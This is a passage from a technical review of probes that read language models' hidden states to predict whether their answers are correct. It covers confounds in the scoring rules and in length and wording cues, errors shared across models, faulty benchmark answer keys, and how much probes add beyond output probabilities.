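Some automatic scoring rules also favour short answers. One common rule, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the key's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the key. If the key is "Hartford", the answer "Hartford" scores 1. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" contains the whole key, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1) = 0.29. With the usual pass mark of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong.

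*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that an error detector's AUROC can be too high when the detector and the scoring rule share a bias, such as penalising long answers, because agreeing with the rule's mistakes then counts as correct detection. Mistakes unrelated to the detector's scores only pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

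One study tested eight detectors with seven scoring rules, on four models and four datasets. Under rules based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, two baselines that used only the length of the answer did about as well as real detectors. When another language model marked the answers, the same baselines came last. Of the scoring rules, the language-model judges agreed best with human marks on a set of 450 answers.

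The risk is greater for a trained probe than for token probability, because a probe learns from the labels. If the labeling rule rejects long answers, training directly rewards the probe for using length. Srey and colleagues trained probes on labels from different sources and got the highest AUROCs with labels from a language-model judge. But a judge can also be biased, and Santilli and colleagues warn that its mistakes may coincide with the detector's if the same model is used for both.

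### Negations, hedges and other people's answers

Wording is a particular problem in datasets where someone other than the model wrote the answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the 790 answer pairs in the updated TruthfulQA. They trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer text: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the share of hedging words, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary.

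This classifier was not given the question, yet it had an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, it scored 0.592. Negation is a useful clue because the questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. For example, the true answer to whether coughing can stop a heart attack is that it can't. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often the natural one, but a probe can learn to favour denials without learning which claims are false.

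To see whether classifiers trained on hidden states would learn these cues, they wrote 131 new pairs that reversed the usual pattern. The false answers were longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true ones were plain positive statements. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA using the internal representations of nine models, some of them text encoders rather than chat models. On the reversed pairs, five of the nine classifiers picked the true answer less than half the time. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B was right on 27% of these pairs, compared with 63% of another 131 pairs with natural wording.

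Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that most reinforced the surface cues. On the remaining 476 pairs, the six features had an AUROC of only 0.528. Training on this cleaned set greatly raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs, to 45%, but this was still below chance. The reversed pairs are an extreme test, since few real texts combine plain truths with heavily hedged falsehoods. But they show that a probe can learn the style of the true answers, even when it has access to thousands of internal features.

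Other datasets have much stronger cues. In HaluEval, which contains right and hallucinated answers, the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. The six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) trained a probe on the same dataset with Llama-3.3-70B. It scored 0.96, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead.

They then looked for datasets without this problem. Their probe scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which they treat as a set of freely written answers, but 0.47, no better than guessing, on RAGTruth, where experts had marked answers based on retrieved documents. Their conclusion that probes can work well under controlled conditions depends heavily on the HaluBench result. But Namjoo and colleagues found that about two thirds of HaluBench comes word for word from HaluEval, and that the six features have an AUROC of 0.971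 on that part. The probe's 0.91 may therefore be due largely to the length of the answers. RAGTruth tests whether an answer is faithful to a document rather than whether the model knows a fact, so it isn't a fair test of correctness probes either.

### A setting where surface features fail

Surface features don't always predict much. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. They used 202 surface features to try to predict what the model would do. These were 100 measures of the words in the question, 100 of the words in the answer, and the length of each.

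The features did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.564 for whether the model would endorse its answer, 0.564 for whether it would change that answer, and 0.585 for whether the second answer would be correct. The hidden state at the line break after the answer predicted endorsement with an AUROC of 0.986. As in Lu's study, that state comes before the request for a verdict.

A probe could gain little from answer length or wording here, because most answers were one to three tokens long and the model had written them all itself. Trivia questions also vary more than ParaRel's prompts, which repeat a small number of relations. And 100 measures based on words describe a question more crudely than a sentence encoder does, so they may have missed differences between topics.

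The study is strong evidence that a probe can read a model's self-judgement without relying on surface features. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because Kumaran and colleagues didn't test whether the surface features could predict if the first answer was right. The probe had a small advantage in predicting whether the second answer was correct, scoring 0.614 against the surface features' 0.585 on wrong answers that the model had changed.

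### What a comparison within one question removes

A probe choosing between two answers to the same question can't tell them apart by the question's topic, difficulty or form, or by how familiar its subject is. The answers can still differ in length and wording.

| Shortcut | Available before the model answers? | Can it help to rank two answers to one question? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Yes | No |
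| Difficulty | Yes | No |
| Type of question | Yes | No |
| Length of the prompt | Yes | No |
| Length of the answer | Only as a forecast | Yes |
| Hedging and negation | Only as a forecast | Yes |

The probes of Seo and colleagues and Di Cicco can't rank answers, because they read the hidden state before the model writes the answer. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested several detectors that read the answer, including probes, on programs in a language the detectors hadn't been trained on. The AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem.

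TruthfulQA and HaluEval show why this comparison isn't enough. Both pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so topic and difficulty are equal, but six features of the text still separate the answers. Ruling out length requires pairs of similar length, as in Lu's matched conflict cases, where the probes still favoured answers the model endorsed. Those probes were also trained on maths and film questions, so they couldn't have learned from their training labels that negations in TruthfulQA tend to appear in the true answers.

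## Can a probe spot the errors that many models share?

Even a probe that doesn't rely on shortcuts such as length and wording can mark a false statement as true if the model has learned the falsehood. A second model might help reveal the error, through either its answers or a probe on its hidden states, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Language models share many errors, and the most careful comparison of probes across models leaves out the questions that both models get wrong. So there is little evidence that a probe can spot a shared error, and some reason to doubt it.

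### How often models give the same wrong answer

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. Pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a second set, mostly with ten options per question, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and other shared characteristics.

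Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each, and for every pair used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each wrong option attracts answers. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than this predicted. On a scale where 0 is the predicted level and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. But the excess doesn't measure how common shared misconceptions are, because the correction also subtracts any misconception that nearly all models hold, and part of the excess may come from models failing the same questions.

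Shared errors are hardest to notice when the models are confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times per run and the Claude models ten times. Ding then took each model's most common answer.

Models can also agree because they favour the same option letters, so Ding compared the results with a permutation null. This shuffles each model's wrong answers across questions while keeping the number of times it wrongly chose each letter. The shuffled answers show how often the models would agree through letter preferences alone.

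| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share after shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

On the questions that both models got wrong, each model's most common answer made up an average of 84% to 93% of GPT-4.1's samples and 70% to 87% of Claude's, so the shared errors were mostly not hesitant guesses that happened to coincide. But there were so few of these questions that one more or one fewer match would change each comparison's share of matches by seven or eight percentage points. The three comparisons also aren't independent, because they all use the same GPT-4.1 answers.

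All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions. For one of these, the answer key lists B, but every model chose D, including GPT-4.1, which otherwise tends to avoid D. A shared misconception could explain this, but so could a mistake in the key.

### Misconceptions and faulty answer keys

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists three faults that can make a right answer count as wrong: an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key, and a grader that rejects the answer's format. All three can look like shared misconceptions, because good models tend to give the same right answer and are all marked wrong.

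A small case study shows how hard the distinction can be. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, looked for GPQA questions on which Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 all gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Liu found six among the 198 questions. In two, the answer was right and the grader had rejected its format. Liu attributes the other four to conventions or assumptions that the models share.

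One of the four is a chemistry question about an enthalpy of formation. Every model answered 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer in the key is 11.44 kJ per gram. Liu counts this as a shared error caused by the convention of reporting energy per mole. But Liu also describes the two figures as the same quantity in different units, so the models were right unless the question asked for a value per gram. A physics question about a particle accelerator is a clearer example of a shared error. All four models made the same assumption about how to count a particle's revolutions and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

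Even if all four errors are real, they make up only 2% of the questions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 5%. Liu argues that such errors are rarer in mathematics and reports none in a pooled set of 530 problems. But in the paper's main results, the four models gave the same wrong answer on 4.0% of 674 olympiad problems, compared with 3.0% of the GPQA questions before the grading faults were removed.

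A larger audit suggests that faulty answer keys explain many apparent misconceptions in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 94 questions that all twelve models got wrong, with at least eight choosing the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question and then judged the key, without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, checked every objection. The objection stood for 59 of the 94 questions (63%). For 45 of those 59, Claude Opus 5.5's answer matched the one most of the models had chosen.

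The other 35 questions are better candidates for shared misconceptions, but the audit can't show for certain which questions reflect them. Claude might share a false belief with the twelve models and reject a correct answer key because of it. The disputed questions are therefore being released for clinicians to review.

Other checks also suggest that agreement among models doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three GPQA questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed a wrong option twice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 GPQA questions as suspicious. Weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same plausible option that the key marked wrong. A wrong key would produce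 this pattern, but so could tempting wrong options, which GPQA's writers included by design. Two other experts also had to answer each question correctly before it entered the set.

These faults can reverse the meaning of a probe's result. If the answer key is wrong, a probe that gives the models' shared answer a high score may be reading the truth, but the test counts this as a failure. Training on the same label would teach the probe to reject a right answer.

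### Self-probes and external probes

If a model's hidden states contain private information about its own errors, a probe on those states should predict the errors better than a probe on another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They recorded whether each model answered correctly, then trained two types of probe to predict this:

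- A self-probe reads the hidden states of the model that gives the answer.
- An external probe reads another model's hidden states for the same question, but its labels still say whether the first model was right.

Self-probes and external probes both read the last token of the question, before any answer. On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that they were more informative about the questions in general.

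Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between the models could hide a real advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. To see why this matters, suppose that models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

If a probe on B's hidden states detected only whether B would be right, it would predict A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, without any information specific to A.

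Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which they call the disagreement subset. They still trained the probes on all questions. In the disagreement subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe trained only on that subset could score well by detecting B's success and predicting the opposite for A, without learning anything private about A.

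On this subset, self-probes consistently beat external probes on factual questions, by about 5%. That figure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closed:

(self-probe AUROC − external AUROC) / (1 − external AUROC).

The gains in AUROC itself were smaller. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as another source of external probes, the three original models' self-probes gained 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The published percentages imply that the self-probes' own AUROCs were only about 0.50 to 0.57, so even self-probes were poor predictors on the questions that separate the models. The gains were larger at the best layers, but the implied AUROCs still didn't exceed 0.59.

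The gap may also overstate how much private information the self-probe used, because some of the gap comes from the external probe doing worse on the disagreement subset. An external probe trained on all questions learns to rely partly on signs that B will succeed. Those signs are a useful proxy for A's success across all questions, but they point the wrong way on the disagreement subset. This effect still suggests that hidden states contain information specific to each model, because otherwise B's states would contain no private signal to mislead the probe.

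On maths, self-probes had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while factual recall depends on what each model memorised. In line with this explanation, the self-probe's advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, where the model may be retrieving facts. The smaller maths set is weak evidence either way, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

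### The errors this test leaves out

The disagreement subset excludes every question that both models get wrong. In the example above, this removes 30 of A's 40 errors, including any that come from a misconception A and B share. A self-probe could therefore do well on the subset by detecting gaps in A's knowledge that B doesn't share, such as an actor's name, and still miss every common myth.

The full test sets include shared errors, but also questions that are just obscure or hard. Both types of probe can score well on those questions by detecting difficulty, as the encoder of Seo and colleagues did. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. Those words are enough to recognise an unfamiliar subject, but a probe that relies on unfamiliarity may miss a familiar myth.

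A good test would take a wrong answer that several models endorse, check the answer key carefully, and see whether each model's probe ranks the right answer above it. This would work better than testing only the models' own answers to questions they all get wrong, because those answers would all have the same label and AUROC needs both right and wrong answers. Lu's TruthfulQA comparison came close to this test, and its probes mostly favoured the answers that the models endorsed. But Lu selected those cases for each model separately, so the models may not share those errors.

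### Correctness predictors that serve many models

A predictor that works for several models must rely on something other than one model's private knowledge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned language models to predict whether a given model's answer was right. These predictors read text, such as the question and the answer, whereas a probe reads another model's hidden states.

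They first had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, with these AUROCs:

| Predictor | Model it predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, especially when it could see the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. They conclude that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, in which two small models trained on the same data predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own.

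Averaging over the two models cancels the difference in their strength. Predicting oneself then scored slightly higher than predicting the other model when only the question was visible (0.755 against 0.743), but slightly lower when the answer was visible too (0.813 against 0.830). The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models showed the same reversal. One possible explanation is that a model has a little information that other models lack about which questions it will fail, but tends to classify its own wrong answers as correct when it reads them. The differences are small, so this explanation is tentative.

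Results without any fine-tuning partly support the idea that models are worse at judging their own answers than other models' answers. Five models each judged answers from all five. Gemma3-4B scored 0.587 on its own answers and between 0.633 and 0.736 on the others'. Qwen3-8B, the strongest judge, also did worst on its own answers, but Mistral-7B did best on its own.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one Qwen3-8B predictor, which they call a generalised correctness model, on the records of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of separate predictors trained for each model, with the same total amount of training data. It also beat a specialised predictor on Phi-3-mini, a model whose records were not in its training data. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that wrote the answer lowered the AUROC only from 0.852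 to 0.847.

So most of what predicts correctness is common to many models, including which questions are hard, how answers are phrased, and whether the predictor can answer correctly. None of these is self-knowledge, and the last is useful only when the predictor doesn't hold the same false belief. If it does, it will tend to mark the error as correct. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The judging models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they counted a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

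Training on many models' records could still help spot some shared errors, because the labels show which topics all eight models often get wrong. But as in the earlier film-cast example, the predictor would be learning where models go wrong rather than the facts.

### Why averaging over models need not help

One could also train a separate probe on each model and average the scores. Suppose three probes score a shared falsehood 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the right answer 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the falsehood still ranks above the right answer.

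More generally, each probe's error on an answer can be split into a part c that all the probes share and a part u that is specific to one probe. If the specific parts are independent, averaging M probes leaves an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/M.

Adding probes shrinks the second term but never the first.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect on answers rather than probe scores. They asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities that people can't easily look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of ρ = 0.591 across questions. The number of independent answers that N such answers are worth is

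N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so 30 answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7. Mistakes in the key weren't the main cause. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only 5.3%.

Unlike plain averaging, a probe learns from labels. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction to labelled questions, it removed the models' overall bias but left their errors on individual questions unchanged. A probe would need some feature that separates shared falsehoods from shared truths.

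Combining models helps when their mistakes differ. On 30 competition problems, Liu's four-model panel was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from one model. Across five benchmarks, the correlation between errors averaged 0.47 for models from different families and 0.68 for repeated samples from one model. Models from different families therefore still share many errors.

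Liu gives a formula for how often all M models agree on the same wrong answer. If a is their average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer, the rate is

s^M × ∏ [((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)], with j running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/ρ − 1.

For four models that each have an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.5, the product is 0.123, so all four are wrong on about 12% of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. With s = 0.7, all four give the same wrong answer on about 3% of questions, and no measure of agreement between their answers can detect those errors.

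Errors shared by every model may be rare even when errors shared by most models are common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Averaging probes that read each model's belief would probably fail in the same way, since each model in the majority would push the average towards the shared error.

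## When does a probe add something beyond the output probabilities?

A probe alone often predicts correctness better than the probability a model assigns to its answer. Much of that advantage disappears when the probe is compared with a detector that uses all the output-side information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding hidden states to such a detector raised its AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.06. Hidden states and output probabilities inevitably share some information, because a model computes the probabilities from the hidden states.

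### From the last hidden state to the probabilities

After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's hidden state to a standard size, a step called normalisation. It then multiplies the result, h, by a matrix that has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token i a score, or logit, equal to wᵢ·h. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

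pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden state has numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary and an estimated 4,600 numbers in its hidden state. Since every logit is a weighted sum of the same numbers, the logits together can't contain more information than the hidden state does. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) discusses this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck.

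The list doesn't contain much less, either. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show how to get back from the probabilities to the hidden state. Taking the logarithms of two probabilities and subtracting them cancels the sum at the bottom of the fraction:

log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ)·h.

Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation in h. With as many independent equations as h has entries, we can solve for h.

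The two-number hidden state from the first section is h = (2, −1). If the vocabulary has three tokens with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the logits are 2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114. The two entries of h can be recovered from these probabilities, since log(0.844/0.114) = 2 and log(0.042/0.114) = −1. Any linear probe's scores on h could therefore be computed exactly from the three probabilities.

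So a linear probe on the normalised final state can't beat a linear classifier on the full list of log probabilities for the same token. In practice, a little information is lost because normalisation discards the overall size of the hidden state and computers round the probabilities. But enough survives that Nazir and colleagues could use these lists to reconstruct prompts they couldn't see. Their method recovered 24% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts word for word from the probabilities for a single next token, and 51% from those for 64 successive tokens.

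### Where a probe can find more

The usual token-probability score uses just one number from each of these lists, the probability of the token the model picked. Suppose a model begins its reply to a question about the capital of Connecticut with "Hartford", at a probability of 0.6. The other 0.4 might belong to "The", which would begin the same answer ("The capital is Hartford"), or to "New", which would begin a different one ("New Haven"). The chosen token's probability and the list's entropy are the same in both cases. A classifier that sees the whole list, or the hidden state behind it, could learn to tell the two cases apart.

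A probe can also read earlier layers. The last layer prepares the next token, so information that doesn't help predict that token may fade before it gets there. Researchers can check what the middle layers would have predicted by applying the output matrix to their hidden states, a method called the logit lens. The tuned lens first applies a trained correction for each layer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses both lenses to predict correctness, with features such as how uncertain each layer's prediction is and how highly it ranks the token the model finally outputs. The final probabilities don't show whether an answer was already the top prediction in the middle layers or became so only near the end.

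The probe's token position also matters. The model computes the probability of "Hartford" from the hidden state just before that word. A probe at "Hartford" reads the next hidden state, which the model computes with its own answer as input. The output probabilities at that point are for the next token, such as a comma. Kumaran and colleagues liken the difference between the two hidden states to that between recalling a fact and recognising one. A probe on or after the answer therefore benefits from an extra step of computation, as does a prompt that asks the model whether its answer is right.

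Hidden states also contain some of the information in the output probabilities. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used regression to predict a text's log probability from its hidden states, with moderate success. Adding the log probability to a grammaticality probe made little difference. If correctness probes work the same way, part of a probe's standalone score comes from information that the output probability also provides.

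### Gains that don't need hidden states

A probe can also look better than token probability for reasons that would disappear if the output were used better. For example, a model may split its probability among several wordings of the same answer, as described in the first section. Suppose it gives a right answer in three wordings with a probability of 0.3 each, and gives a wrong answer to another question in a single wording with a probability of 0.5. Token probability ranks the wrong answer higher, 0.5 against 0.3, although the model would give the right answer 90% of the time.

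Sampling fixes this without any hidden states. If we draw ten answers to each question and group them by meaning, about nine will agree on the right answer and about five on the wrong one. The simplest score is the share of samples that agree with the answer. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

−Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the share of group c. If all the remaining samples differ from each other, this is about 0.33 for the right answer and 1.50 for the wrong one, and lower means more consistent. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses five samples per question and a language-inference model to decide which ones mean the same thing.

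Measuring agreement takes several times as much computation as generating one answer, and it fails completely when the model repeats the same mistake in every sample. But when samples are available, a probe may add little beyond agreement. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested whether the probe that reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning helps to decide which answers to withhold. The probe added nothing measurable once the baseline included agreement among finished samples.

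Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes on a single answer's hidden states to predict the pattern among the 30. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84, but those where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer with an AUROC of only 0.67. A probe can therefore replace sampling with much less computation, but it works best for errors that sampling would also reveal.

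The other reason is calibration. Models are often overconfident, so their raw probabilities make poor estimates of how often they are right. A probe trained on correctness labels learns the right scale along with the right order, which makes it look better on any measure that depends on the scale. A simple correction called Platt scaling does the same for token probability. It fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled answers and replaces p with

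sigmoid(a·log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 become 0.79, 0.52 and 0.36. If we accept every answer above 0.5, we accept two of the three instead of all of them. But as long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia results, the better-calibrated measure of confidence was slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The confidence Gemma 3 27B stated in words had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for token probability. But token probability had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence.

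Wording and calibration may not explain all of a probe's lead over the output probabilities. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On 400 noisy test inputs, a classifier on the hidden states scored 0.665 and the model's confidence scored 0.575. The paper also tested ten alternatives to the classifier. Four of them (Platt scaling, the least confident token, token entropy and answer length) did not do noticeably better than confidence. Another used the hidden states to detect corrupted inputs. It did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.986, but it barely helped to predict errors, and combining it with confidence gave only 0.581. None of the ten used agreement among samples, so it isn't clear how much of the classifier's lead would remain over a method that did.

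### Measuring the conditional gain

To find out what hidden states add, we have to build the best detector we can from the output-side information S, add the hidden states H, and compare:

conditional gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S).

Li and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model read the description of a software weakness or attack technique and had to produce its catalogue identifier. A response counted as an error only if it contained an invented identifier, meaning one that was in neither the prompt nor the catalogue, so a real but wrong identifier would pass. The other task had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions, and each model got 18% or 19% of them wrong.

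They divided the output-side information into five blocks:

- the answer itself (the identifier or the chosen letter)
- its surface form, such as length and format
- its text
- token probabilities, entropy and agreement among samples, plus the model's stated confidence in the recall task
- the prompt

They combined the blocks by stacking, training a separate logistic regression on each block to predict errors and then another to weight the five scores. To measure what a probe added, they retrained this last classifier with a sixth score, from a probe at about 70% of the model's depth. The scores used to train it came from classifiers that hadn't been trained on the answers being scored. Otherwise, a classifier that had memorised its training data would have looked reliable and received too much weight.

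| Model and task | Output side | Hidden states alone | Both | Conditional gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

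All four gains are positive, so the hidden states contained some information that the baseline lacked. But the probes that performed best alone added the least. On recall, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.944 alone but improved the combined detector by less than 0.002.

### Why a strong probe can add so little

The gains differ between tasks partly because a baseline of 0.989 leaves only 0.011 to gain. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, the gains are much closer: the two recall gains are 14% each, and the multiple-choice gains are 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama.

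The rest of the probe's evidence overlaps with the output-side information, and we can estimate how much with the bell-curve formula used earlier for question-side and model-side signals. If Qwen's hidden states and output-side information were independent sources of evidence, combining them should raise the AUROC by 0.008 on the recall task and 0.087 on the multiple-choice task. The actual gains were about a fifth of that for recall and a third for multiple choice. So even in the multiple-choice task, where the probe alone beat the whole baseline, most of its evidence was already available from the output.

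The recall baseline is also stronger than it would be in real use. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. Li and colleagues didn't let any prompt appear in both the training and test data, but the same identifiers could appear in both, so a classifier could remember which ones the model had invented. It couldn't do that for an identifier it had never seen. Hidden states might help more with new identifiers, but Li and colleagues' data don't allow an estimate.

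### How the baseline changes the gain

The multiple-choice results depend heavily on what the baseline includes. When Li and colleagues left out the block with token probabilities and sample agreement, Qwen's baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568 and the conditional gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257. Llama's gain rose to 0.222. The gains grew only because the baselines were weaker; the complete detectors got worse, scoring 0.825 for Qwen and 0.782 for Llama. A study that compared a probe with only answer length and question text could overstate the gain by a factor of about nine.

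The same results show that the output signals add something to the hidden states. For both models, the complete detector scored about 0.024 higher than the one without the output signals. A company that already runs a probe should therefore still use the token probabilities.

The gain from a probe also depends on how much of the response text the baseline includes. The original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but Llama's typical response was 886 characters long. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 and reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent contribution of Llama's hidden states was also available in its written explanation.

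The true gain may be even smaller, because the text block counted words and short strings of letters, a crude measure of an explanation's content. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens as the probe did about as well as the probe. The paper also tested a probe that read everything up to the line with the final answer. On 680 logic questions, this added 0.111 to a baseline of length and token confidence. But in an audit of 510 of those questions, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been using a conclusion already stated in the text. On 599 new questions, with proof depth and prompt length in the baseline, the gain was 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

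Stacking can distort the result. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline scored slightly lower than one of its own components, the block of token probabilities and sample agreement, which scored about 0.826 alone. Against that block, the gain is 0.023 instead of 0.029. But Li and colleagues read just one layer, and a better choice of layer might have raised the gain. More powerful classifiers didn't help. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, a small neural network gained 0.005, compared with 0.029 for logistic regression, probably because 1,750 examples are few for a classifier with so many weights.

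### Comparisons with a single score

Earlier work mostly compared a probe with one output-side score at a time, which does not measure the conditional gain. Orgad and colleagues' 2024 results did much to establish that probes do better than probability-based scores. The table shows their results for the best of four token scores (the average or minimum over the whole response or the exact answer), the better of two versions of P(True), and a probe at the end of the exact answer. WinoBias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to.

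| Model | Dataset | Best token score | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

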